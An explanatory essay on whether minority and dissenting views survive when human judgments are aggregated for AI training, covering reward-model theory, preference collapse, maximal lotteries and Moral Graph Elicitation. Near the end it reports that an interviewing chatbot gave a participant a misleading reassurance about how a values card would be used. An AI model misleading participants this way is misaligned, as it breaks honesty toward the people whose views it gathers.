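# Measuring whether minority and dissenting views survive when values are aggregated for AI

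## What it means for a minority view to survive aggregation

Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human judgments to decide how those systems should behave. A model trained only to predict text will reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones, so developers ask people which replies are better and adjust the model to match. Those people disagree, so a developer who wants one model for everyone has to combine their conflicting judgments into a single training signal. This step is called aggregation. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has long examined the same problem in voting. Research that tries to preserve the disagreement in AI systems is called pluralistic alignment.

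A value representation is whatever stores what people care about and guides the model. The usual kind is a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. It learns from annotators, often paid contractors, who see two replies and pick the better one. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that score well, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared judgment. When the conflicts reflect real disagreement, the scores are close to those of the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

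*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a moral graph instead of an average. A chatbot interviews each participant and writes a short values card describing what that person pays attention to in a meaningful choice. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context, and the graph stores those judgments as arrows between cards. Klingefjord and colleagues object to averaging because people often disagree just because their circumstances differ, and an average discards the information about which value suits which circumstances. They also think that people's values improve with experience, and that an average therefore holds back those who have learned the most.

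### A hundred residents and three answers

Suppose a city asks 100 residents whether to expand its car-free streets. They can answer expand broadly (A), expand with exemptions (B), or keep current access (C). The question and answers come from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), but the residents and their rankings are invented.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
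|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | A | C |
| 10 | C | B | A |

A beats B by 70 to 30, and both beat C by 90 to 10. If the city must pick one policy, A is the obvious choice, and few people would call that unfair. It is less obvious what happens to the preference of the 30 residents who prefer B to A, because that depends on the details of the process.

### From judgment to output

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps: annotators rank outputs, and the developer combines the rankings, fits a reward model to them, and tunes the language model against that reward model. A finer division into elicitation, recording, aggregation, selection of a winner, training and output makes it easier to see where a view is lost. The view of the ten residents who favour C can be lost at any of these stages.

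Elicitation covers both whom the developer asks and what they get to choose from. For InstructGPT, an influential 2022 model, OpenAI used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cutoff when it selected annotators, as Coyne recounts. That is sensible for getting consistent labels, but it is a poor way to find out who disagrees. The options offered matter as much as who is asked. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the replies of 21 language models to the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely, but the models' replies did not. When the researchers drew four replies at a time in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained one that fitted traditional values. A grieving person who wants religious comfort cannot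 pick it if all four replies are secular. Asking a model outright for four replies that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%, so much of this loss looks easy to avoid. It is hard to repair afterwards, though, because training cannot recover an option that nobody was offered, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. In the city, a ballot with only A and B on it would turn C's ten supporters into ten apparent supporters of B.

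The recording format then limits what anyone can know about the people who did answer. A choice between two replies doesn't record the person's reasons or how strongly they feel, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the lack of information about strength as a weakness of this kind of data. A resident with limited mobility and a resident who runs a delivery business may both rank C first for different reasons, but their rankings won't show the difference. The moral graph records reasons but can leave out positions. If a participant opens with a slogan such as "Defund the Police", the interviewer asks about choices that person has actually made and what mattered in them, so the resulting card may not mention the policy position the participant came in with.

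Aggregation can remove a view even when the record is complete. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce each comparison to its majority label before training. For the city, this leaves three labels: A over B, A over C, and B over C. A hundred residents who all ranked A, then B, then C would produce the same labels, so no method can distinguish the divided city from a unanimous one using the labels alone. Keeping the vote shares is better, but different sets of rankings can produce exactly the same shares. Suppose 60 residents ranked A, B, C; 20 ranked B, A, C; 10 ranked A, C, B; and 10 ranked B, C, A. The shares are again 70 to 30 for A over B and 90 to 10 for both A over C and B over C, even though nobody puts C first.

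Selecting one winner loses answers that most people would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts drawn from local online discussion. Three participants judged the three replies to each prompt, and each participant could accept any number of them. For 79% of prompts, two or more replies were each accepted by at least two of the three participants, and a single-winner rule would keep only one. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for Malaysia as a union with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

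Participants accepted about 65% of all the replies they saw. If they had accepted replies independently at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern, close to the observed 79%. The count still shows that picking a winner discards acceptable replies, but the participants' written justifications are better evidence for the claim that the discarded replies reflect distinct cultural viewpoints.

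Developers then choose how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring replies, and Halpern and colleagues show that a strong push can turn a slight difference in score into a large difference in how often the model gives each reply. Developers also repeat the cycle as they gather new data, so any narrowing can compound.

Even if a model still produces every view, some can be lost when the system chooses which answer to return. Some systems sample several answers to a question and return one from the largest group of similar answers. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested such a method and describes the suppression of minority answers as its expected behaviour on questions where reasonable people differ. The user gets no sign that the system made a choice. In that experiment the method changed little, because the model's samples were already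 nearly alike. But if a model gave A, B and C in the city's proportions, drawing 25 answers and returning the most common would yield A almost every time.

### Minority views, dissent and demographic minorities

A minority view is a position that a small share of the people consulted hold, whoever they are. In the city, C is a minority view, and so is ranking B first.

A dissenting view is one that rejects the aggregated outcome, however many people hold it. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment across race and religion. If a system adopts the 49% position, nearly half the sample dissents. By contrast, the city's 20 supporters of B hold a minority view, but A is their second choice and they may be content with it. The ten who rank A last are more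 plainly dissenters.

A demographic minority, such as Black Americans, is different from a minority view because its members can disagree with one another. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.44 among Black participants and 0.35 among White participants. Recruiting the right number of people from each group is worth doing for other reasons, but with agreement that low, it cannot show that any particular opinion survived aggregation.

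Minority status also depends on the question. The same person may be in the majority on streets and in the minority on schools. A person can also be in the minority on several questions and lose on each. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a user with unusual tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three.

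### Four tests of survival

Four tests determine whether view C has survived: whether it is recorded at all, whether it appears in the right proportion (about ten in a hundred), whether its supporters' reasons are recorded with it, and whether it affects the model's output.

A good score on one of these can hide a failure on another. Wu and Bodhwani give an example that fits the city. People choose among three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a system predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Most scoring methods would count this as a small error because only a tenth of the total is in the wrong place, but the prediction leaves out an answer that one person in ten chose. They also note that a model can match how often people give each answer without capturing why they give it.

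Effect is the hardest to test. The direct way is to remove the ten residents' judgments, rebuild the system and see whether its output changes. If nothing changes, their view was stored but had no influence. A view can also have influence without appearing in the output. The ten residents might, for example, shift the city's model from recommending A towards recommending B, even though no reply ever mentions C.

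### Three aims for a pluralistic model

Much of the research starts from three aims that *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes. An "Overton pluralistic" model covers the range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the span of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A "steerably pluralistic" model answers faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

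Three models could answer the car-free streets question in different ways. The first sets out A, B and C in every reply, giving each a fair paragraph. This covers the range of views but doesn't show that seven in ten residents favour A. The second gives a single answer each time, choosing A in 70% of conversations, B in 20% and C in 10%. Its answers match the shares exactly, but each resident who asks hears only one view and may never learn that others exist. The third always recommends A unless someone asks for the case for keeping car access, which it then argues well. It can present a requested view, but it neither covers the range of views nor matches their shares.

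Which failure matters depends on the use. Someone simulating a survey needs the share holding each view to be right, while a resident making up their mind probably benefits more from seeing the range of views. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a single model may not be able to meet all three aims.

Meeting an aim also doesn't show that anybody's judgment survived. The last of the three models may produce good arguments for C only because its original training text contained many of them, not because the ten residents contributed anything. Wu and Bodhwani raise a similar worry about models that respond to a demographic label with a stereotype instead of what members of the group have said.

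### Reasons to let a view go

Some recorded disagreement doesn't reflect an actual view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes answer without having a stable preference, and that developers lack good tools for telling when this happens. For example, a few of the city's ten might have ranked the options carelessly.

Some minority views are mistaken, and for Coyne the right way to treat them depends on why the developer asked people. If annotators stand in for the developer's own judgment, disagreement among them is noise. If they are witnesses to a fact, the majority view of many independent judges can be a good guide to it. If they are a sample of what the community thinks, the developer needs to measure the spread of opinion, which a majority label discards. If they are representatives with some authority over the system, majority rule is a reasonable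 default, especially when there are many votes and people who lose one can expect to win others.

Views can also be harmful. A model that faithfully matches a population will repeat its cruel opinions as often as people hold them, and a model that covers every position may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest filtering views for reasonableness, which could include requiring a minimum level of support. Where to set that minimum is a judgment call that affects which views survive. C stays in the city's answer if the threshold is 5%, but not if it is 15%.

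Some decisions allow only one answer, such as whether a street is open to cars at noon. Even when a reply could include every view, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that including one group's perspective may lower another group's approval, and that longer replies are harder to read. Their results suggest that the loss of approval is modest. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated replies on 20 divisive issues. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for a reply with a short paragraph for each side than for one that simply took the reader's side. However, this finding is about two large camps, so it doesn't show how readers would respond to a third paragraph for a position that one person in ten holds.

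Somebody has to draw these lines, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even methods built to widen the range of views still define which views are allowed. It also notes that many communities, Indigenous groups in particular, do not want AI developers to collect their opinions at all. The four tests would misclassify this case, because these communities asked to be absent from the value representation.

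## Theory: what a single reward score does with disagreement

The mathematical theory is well developed for two of the stages at which a view can disappear: fitting a reward model to pooled choices, and training a language model against that reward model. The two stages lose different things, and a developer who fixes one can still lose the view at the other.

### The formula and its loss

Most reward models rest on a formula for noisy choices that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply $a$ has a score $r(a)$, and the chance that a person picks $a$ over $b$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

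$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers find the scores by minimising a loss over all the recorded comparisons:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

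A comparison adds a lot to the loss when the rejected reply has the higher score. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so one score can be set to zero.

This is a reasonable description of one person who wavers, but it fits a crowd less well. If 70 residents firmly prefer A to B and 30 firmly prefer B to A, the loss is the same as for a single indecisive person who picks A seven times in ten. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model. The clearest example is the annotator's identity. Another is the instruction the annotator was following, since some datasets mix judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness.

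### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the share of people who prefer it to each other option, averaged over those options. In the city, A beats B by 70 to 30, and both beat C by 90 to 10. A therefore scores (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8, B scores (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6, and C scores 0.1.

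The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who actually preferred $a$ to $c$. The left side is the model's predicted total of wins for $a$, and the right side is the observed total. So the fit reproduces every option's average win rate, and because a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores fall in the same order as the Borda counts. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results.

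The fit does not have to get any single contest right. For the city, the scores come out at about 2.60 for A, 1.89 for B and 0 for C, which gives these predictions:

| Contest | Residents who prefer the first option | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 67% |
| A against C | 90% | 93% |
| B against C | 90% | 87% |

A's two predictions average 80%, B's average 60% and C's average 10%, as the theorem requires, but each individual prediction is off by about three points because there are only two gaps to adjust and three shares to match. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a formula that describes every individual in a population may not describe the population as a whole.

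The same scores imply a share for each answer, in proportion to $e^{r}$. These shares are about 64% for A, 32% for B and 5% for C, compared with 70%, 20% and 10% of residents' first choices. C loses half its share before any optimisation, while B gains because 80 residents rank it second.

The other city described earlier, where nobody puts C first, has the same vote shares, so it gets the same scores and the same 5%, which is too high there. The 5% therefore shouldn't be read as a distorted count of C's supporters.

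### When the scores match average utility

A developer might accept all this if the scores at least tracked average utility, meaning how much each option is worth to people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they do when disagreement isn't about any option in particular. More precisely, if the differences between people's valuations of an option and its average valuation follow the same distribution for every option, independently from one option to the next, and that distribution meets a mild technical requirement, then the fitted scores and average utility rank the options in the same order.

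Their main example violates the condition. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the customers are high-income and, using invented utilities, that a reply about the grant lowers each high-income customer's utility by 1 and raises each low-income customer's by 10. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so the chatbot should bring up the grant. But 80% of the choices favour the alternative, so the fitted score for the grant reply is lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Raising the gain from 10 to 1,000 would not change the fitted scores, because each low-income customer's choice would still count only once per comparison.

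Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case where the fit goes wrong even though the majority is right in every contest, so a mistaken majority can't fully explain the failure. Sixty percent of people value option $a$ at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value option $b$ at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values option $c$ at 2. Average utility is 6 for $a$, 2.8 for $b$ and 2 for $c$, and 60% of people prefer $a$ to each alternative. Yet $b$ has the highest Borda score, 0.65 against 0.60 for $a$, because 90% of people prefer $b$ to $c$.

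No algorithm can fix this in general with the same data. Suppose option $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so it is better than $a$ on average. In another, $b$ is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so it is worse on average. Both populations split 50–50 when asked to choose, so an algorithm that sees only these choices cannot distinguish them.

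Ignoring intensity has an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a system that catered to whoever held the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count works against low-income students, but it also works against a small group that intensely wants something harmful.

### Preference collapse

Once the scores exist, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as, known as the reference model. The standard objective is

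$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution over replies and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Apart from a constant, the whole objective equals $-\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide, so the best $\pi$ is that distribution:

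$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this solution to explain why trained models drop minority preferences. If the reference model is uniform, giving A, B and C equally often, then with a penalty weight of 1 the trained model reproduces the reward model's shares exactly. A weight of 0.2 raises every ratio between shares to the fifth power. The reward model's ratio of A to B, about 2 to 1, becomes 34 to 1, and its ratio of A to C, about 13 to 1, becomes roughly 440,000 to 1.

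| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' first choices | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Reward model's shares | 64% | 32% | 5% |
| Trained model, penalty weight 0.2 | 97% | 3% | about 2 in a million |

This is preference collapse. In the city, the fit halved C's share, and the optimisation then cut the remainder by a factor of about 20,000. In the Pell Grant case, by contrast, the fit had already put the options in the wrong order, so a heavier penalty on drift from a uniform reference model would preserve some replies about the grant but would never make them the usual reply.

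Xiao and colleagues stress that collapse can happen even with a perfect reward model. Suppose that 51% of people prefer one reply, 49% prefer the other, and the scores capture this perfectly. With no penalty, a model maximizes its reward by giving the first reply every time. So better data collection, or a better way of combining people's choices into scores, wouldn't be enough to keep the reply that 49% prefer in the output.

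The reference model is a second source of bias, even at a penalty weight of 1. If the city's reference model gives C only 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, the trained model gives C about 0.1% of the time. A reference model that favoured C would have the opposite effect. Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are by drawing pairs of replies from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Very often the reference model gave nearly all the probability in a pair to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect reply length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

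That last finding is weaker evidence about viewpoints than it looks, because a reply is one exact string of words and thousands of different replies can argue for keeping car access. One of them can be far less probable than a particular reply arguing for A, even if the view itself is not rare. The algebra applies to whole viewpoints only if we first add up the probabilities of all the replies that express each one.

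Developers also have a reason to use small penalty weights. Xiao and colleagues note that a learned reward model is usually imperfect, and dividing its scores by the weight may bring them closer to people's true preferences. Their remedy, preference-matching training, changes the penalty so that the language model's shares should match the reward model's. Even if it works perfectly, it returns C to 5%.

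### Averaging is not majority rule

Averaging gives the same result as majority rule in the city example, but the two can differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five voters. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Under the Borda count, a colour gets one point each time a person ranks it above another colour, so red gets 7, blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red wins although three of the five people put blue first.

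They checked this by training a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from such a population. Standard RLHF produced a model that almost always answered red. When they removed green, which was nobody's favourite, from the options, the same method produced a model that almost always answered blue. The answers were single words and the voters were simulated, so the experiment mainly confirms that the theorem holds in real training.

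There is a decent case for red, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard as the wrong answer. Red is nobody's last choice, whereas blue is the last choice of both people in the minority. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability, so it tends to favour compromises over polarising options. This can give dissenters an outcome they can live with, but it does little for a distinctive view that a few people love and most dislike.

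It also rewards strategic voting. If the three who like blue had falsely ranked red last, blue would have won with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues list this incentive to misreport among the consequences of their theorem.

The alternative in *Jackpot!* is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that returns probabilities instead of a single winner. Write $M(a,b)$ for the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$ minus the share who prefer $b$ to $a$. A distribution $p$ over the options is a maximal lottery if, against every other distribution $q$,

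$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,M(a,b)\,q(b) \geq 0$$

In other words, if one option is drawn from $p$ and one from any rival distribution, on average at least as many people will prefer the draw from $p$ as the other. Nash learning from human feedback, a family of training methods, approximates this rule by having the model compete against other versions of itself, without a reward score. For the five voters, the rule returns blue with certainty, and the version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained returned blue almost every time.

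For the hundred residents, the maximal lottery returns A with certainty, because it puts all its probability on any option that beats every rival head to head. B and C get nothing, compared with 32% and 5% in the fitted reward model. A maximal lottery spreads its probability only when majorities conflict, as when one majority prefers red to blue, another blue to green and a third green to red. With three simulated voters in such a cycle, the trained lottery gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green, though the votes gave no good reason to favour it. The method therefore respects majorities, even when they conflict, but gives no probability to the choice of a minority that simply loses.

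Ordinary RLHF can also turn into majority rule, depending on how the developer prepares the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that reducing each comparison to its majority label before fitting produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Blue would win under that rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. It also reports that, under general preferences, majority cycles become nearly certain as the pool of annotators grows. No single set of scores can agree with every majority in a cycle.

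### Relaxing the assumptions

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume three conditions that real training does not meet: unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any reply any score.

Uniform sampling is the easiest assumption to drop. Halpern and colleagues prove the theorem for any distribution of replies, with each option's Borda score weighted by how often its opponents are drawn. These weights can change the winner. In the colour example, red beats blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn, so a developer who showed green less often than that would get blue as the winner from the same five people.

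Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, because language models produce many wordings of the same answer. Suppose the city's ballot has two versions of C that residents find equally good. Refitting the scores raises C's combined share from about 5% to 9%, whereas two versions of A instead would lower C's share to about 3%, even though nobody's opinion has changed in either case. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies in crowded regions, but the developer still has to decide which replies count as close. Two arguments for car access, one about disability and one about deliveries, might count as duplicates under one measure of distance and as different views under another.

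In practice, a reward model is restricted because one set of parameters has to score every reply, so a change that improves one comparison shifts others. For reward models that add up weighted features of a reply, Halpern and colleagues recount a proof that the fitted model can score one reply above another that everyone in the population prefers. This happens when other comparisons dominate the choice of weights. Later work extended the result to richer models. These constructed cases don't show how often this happens, but they do show that training can remove the protection the Borda count gives to unanimous preferences.

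Limited data matters most for rare replies. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give error bounds that depend on how often the least common option appears. If that option appears a tenth as often, the same guarantee takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. A view that few people hold may still appear in many replies, but when few replies express it, the estimate of its score will be poor.

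### How much average utility can go missing

The impossibility result above assumes that people always choose what they prefer. Real people choose less consistently when they care less, so their inconsistency carries some information about how strongly they feel. Gölz and colleagues work out how much this information helps. They scale each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and model the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ as $\sigma(\kappa \cdot [u(x)-u(y)])$, where $\kappa$ measures how sharply choices respond to utility. At $\kappa = 5$, a person picks the better option 62% of the time when the utility gap is 0.1, and 99% of the time when it is 1, the largest possible gap.

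They then define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by what a method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each person answers one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

even with unlimited data. At $\kappa = 5$ this is about 2.5. Maximal lotteries reach that limit. The Borda count does worse, though its distortion is at most the square of the limit, about 6.4.

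The limit comes from a population that includes a minority with strong feelings. Suppose 5% of people value one option at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 95% value that option at 0 and each of the others at about 0.02. At $\kappa = 5$, every pairwise vote splits 50–50. The minority's option is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other, but the vote shares don't distinguish it from the rest. The Pell Grant problem therefore recurs in a setting that was supposed to make it easier.

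The gap between the methods widens when the developer also penalises drift from the reference model. Maximal lotteries keep the same guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, and it is unbounded if the two replies in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. In the example Gölz and colleagues use for the exponential case, RLHF favours a tiny minority. Nearly everyone's favourite is option $c$, which appears in almost all the comparisons but which the reference model almost never produces. The choice is therefore effectively between $a$ and $b$, whose scores depend mostly on how each did against $c$. With $\kappa = 5$, $b$ can score higher because a 3% minority values it very highly, even though about 71% of people would choose $a$ over $b$ directly and $a$ has over six times the average utility.

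This requires a large mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, which is the more natural case. Still, there is good reason not to describe the failure of reward models as a simple bias against minorities, because a single score can also accidentally produce the outcome a small group prefers.

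Even the optimal guarantee covers only the average across users and does not extend to subgroups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one method can satisfy the guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could mean up to $2^K$ learning problems, with less data for each. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, which is easier for demographic groups than for the ten supporters of C, who may share only their view about cars.

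### What a second question would add

Random dictatorship, which picks a resident at random and adopts that person's first choice, would keep C at exactly 10%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport. Its drawback is that one answer in ten would be the option that 90 residents rank last. It also requires first choices, which pooled pairwise data doesn't contain.

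The missing information may be easy to collect. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover which types of people are in the population and in what numbers. In the city example, each resident would choose between A and C and then between B and C, and the two answers would be kept together. In the original city, ten people pick C both times. In the city where nobody ranks C first, ten people pick C over A and a different ten pick C over B, but nobody does both. The pooled shares are the same in both cities, so only the linked answers distinguish them. The time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

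Recording which answers came from the same person isn't enough if the aggregation method ignores that information. The Borda count and maximal lotteries both ignore it, so the limit that Gölz and colleagues found still applies to them, however many comparisons each person makes.

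## Theory: how a moral graph keeps or drops a dissenting value

Klingefjord and colleagues build a moral graph through a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation, which starts from people's reasons instead of their choices between replies. A chatbot interviews each participant about what an AI model should consider when it answers a difficult question. The interview produces a values card, which the system merges with any existing card that has the same meaning. A language model then writes stories about a fictional person who switches from living by one card to living by another, and participants judge whether the person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the graph gains an arrow from the first card to the second. Finally, PageRank, the algorithm Google originally used to rank web pages, picks a winning card for each context.

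### What counts as a value, and what makes one wiser

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that the place is open and that it allows an intimate conversation. Intimacy counts as a value because the person cherishes it about the friendship, whereas being open only makes the dinner possible. Klingefjord and colleagues reject the assumption, made in much alignment work, that preferences are concrete expressions of values and that a model that matches people's preferences therefore also matches their values. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that philosophers increasingly question this assumption too.

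A values card spells out only criteria of this kind, so one word such as "honesty" can produce several cards. One person trying to be honest watches for the limits of their evidence, another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand them, and a third notices whether the words feel true as they speak.

One value counts as wiser than another, for a given person and context, if someone who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The new value may clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with another concern. The comparison concerns one step in one person's thinking, so it doesn't require agreement on a general moral theory. The definition also leaves many pairs of values unranked. On a question about a child who refuses to do homework, participants agreed that igniting curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline, because both aim at a sense of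 achievement and curiosity gets there better. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, which are different goods.

### The case against averaging, voting and bridging

Klingefjord and colleagues object that averaging ignores circumstances and moral learning. They make the same objection to voting on values and to bridging, which favours statements that people from opposing camps both support. A vote selects what is already popular, so a value that few people have learned cannot win, however good it is. Bridging tends to reward vague statements. When an earlier project used it to collect principles for an AI model, one of the resulting statements was "The AI should be fun".

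The paper also considers markets and bargaining, which let people with different values make deals. Markets usually match two parties at a time, and bargaining requires participants to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept, so neither suits a single model with a huge number of users. The moral graph is closer to Wikipedia, where many people work on one shared object and end up approving it. The paper compares the graph's arrows to referrals in a job search. To fill an unusual post, an employer could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone for the best person they know and then follow the chain of referrals.

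A moral graph could help minorities. The Meaning Alignment Institute, which created the moral graph, hoped in its 2023 design document *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* that participants would often judge minority values wiser than majority ones. A doctor with an exceptional bedside manner knows something about advising patients that most people don't, and people without insurance or a bank account notice problems that others have never met. Others may recognise such a value when they read a card describing it, even if they would never have written the card themselves.

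The argument is strongest where people have something to learn, and weaker where they have thought about a question for years and still disagree. The moral graph also still relies on voting, since each arrow depends on a majority, but people vote on whether a person in a story became wiser rather than on which option they want.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) separately supports the point about circumstances. It shows that a broad class of methods for combining moral judgments can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the group to rank one option above another whenever every member does. The paper treats this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. It suggests adding structured dialogue and argument to the process, an approach similar to the interview.

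### What the interview does to a conviction

People asked about their values usually answer with rules, goals or slogans. The chatbot, which is GPT-4 with special instructions, asks about past choices and may also ask about the good that a rule protects or about someone the participant admires. It then checks that the answers describe more than a means to some other goal, and drafts a card that the participant can edit.

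The one complete interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish shows how much can change between a participant's first answer and the resulting card. The question came from an imaginary Christian girl who was considering an abortion. The participant answered that life is sacred to God and that the girl would be committing murder. After several questions about the participant's own past, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which the model should help users follow their religious beliefs.

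The participant first accepted the card, then limited it to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card was personal and wouldn't guide the model's conversations with everyone. The participant rejected the card again, and the chatbot repeated the reassurance. The participant then accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview. The published card omits this limit. The reassurance was also misleading, because *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the first trial, describes the goal as one model that works for everybody.

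The card later joined a branch of the graph about religion. Under the winning card in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", the model should consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. So a claim that abortion is murder became advice to help people follow their religion, and then advice to respect individual conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success because each version is less ideological than the last. It is a success if the participant's deeper concern was living faithfully, and there is some evidence that it was, since the participant said that consulting the Bible brought confidence in difficult decisions. But the participant also claimed that abortion is murder, and that claim was already missing from the first card.

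One transcript can't show how often this rewording happens, but it is deliberate. According to the 2023 design document, if someone offers "white supremacy" as a value, the interviewer should look for a motive such as protecting one's community. This filter works on the form of a statement, so it treats a sincere moral conviction in much the same way as a hateful slogan, even if most people would welcome its use on the slogan. The same document warns of "leading the witness", where the chatbot gives people cards that don't represent their position, or that serve whoever runs the system. It also describes a risk that people who are less introspective, or less fluent in English, will end up with worse cards.

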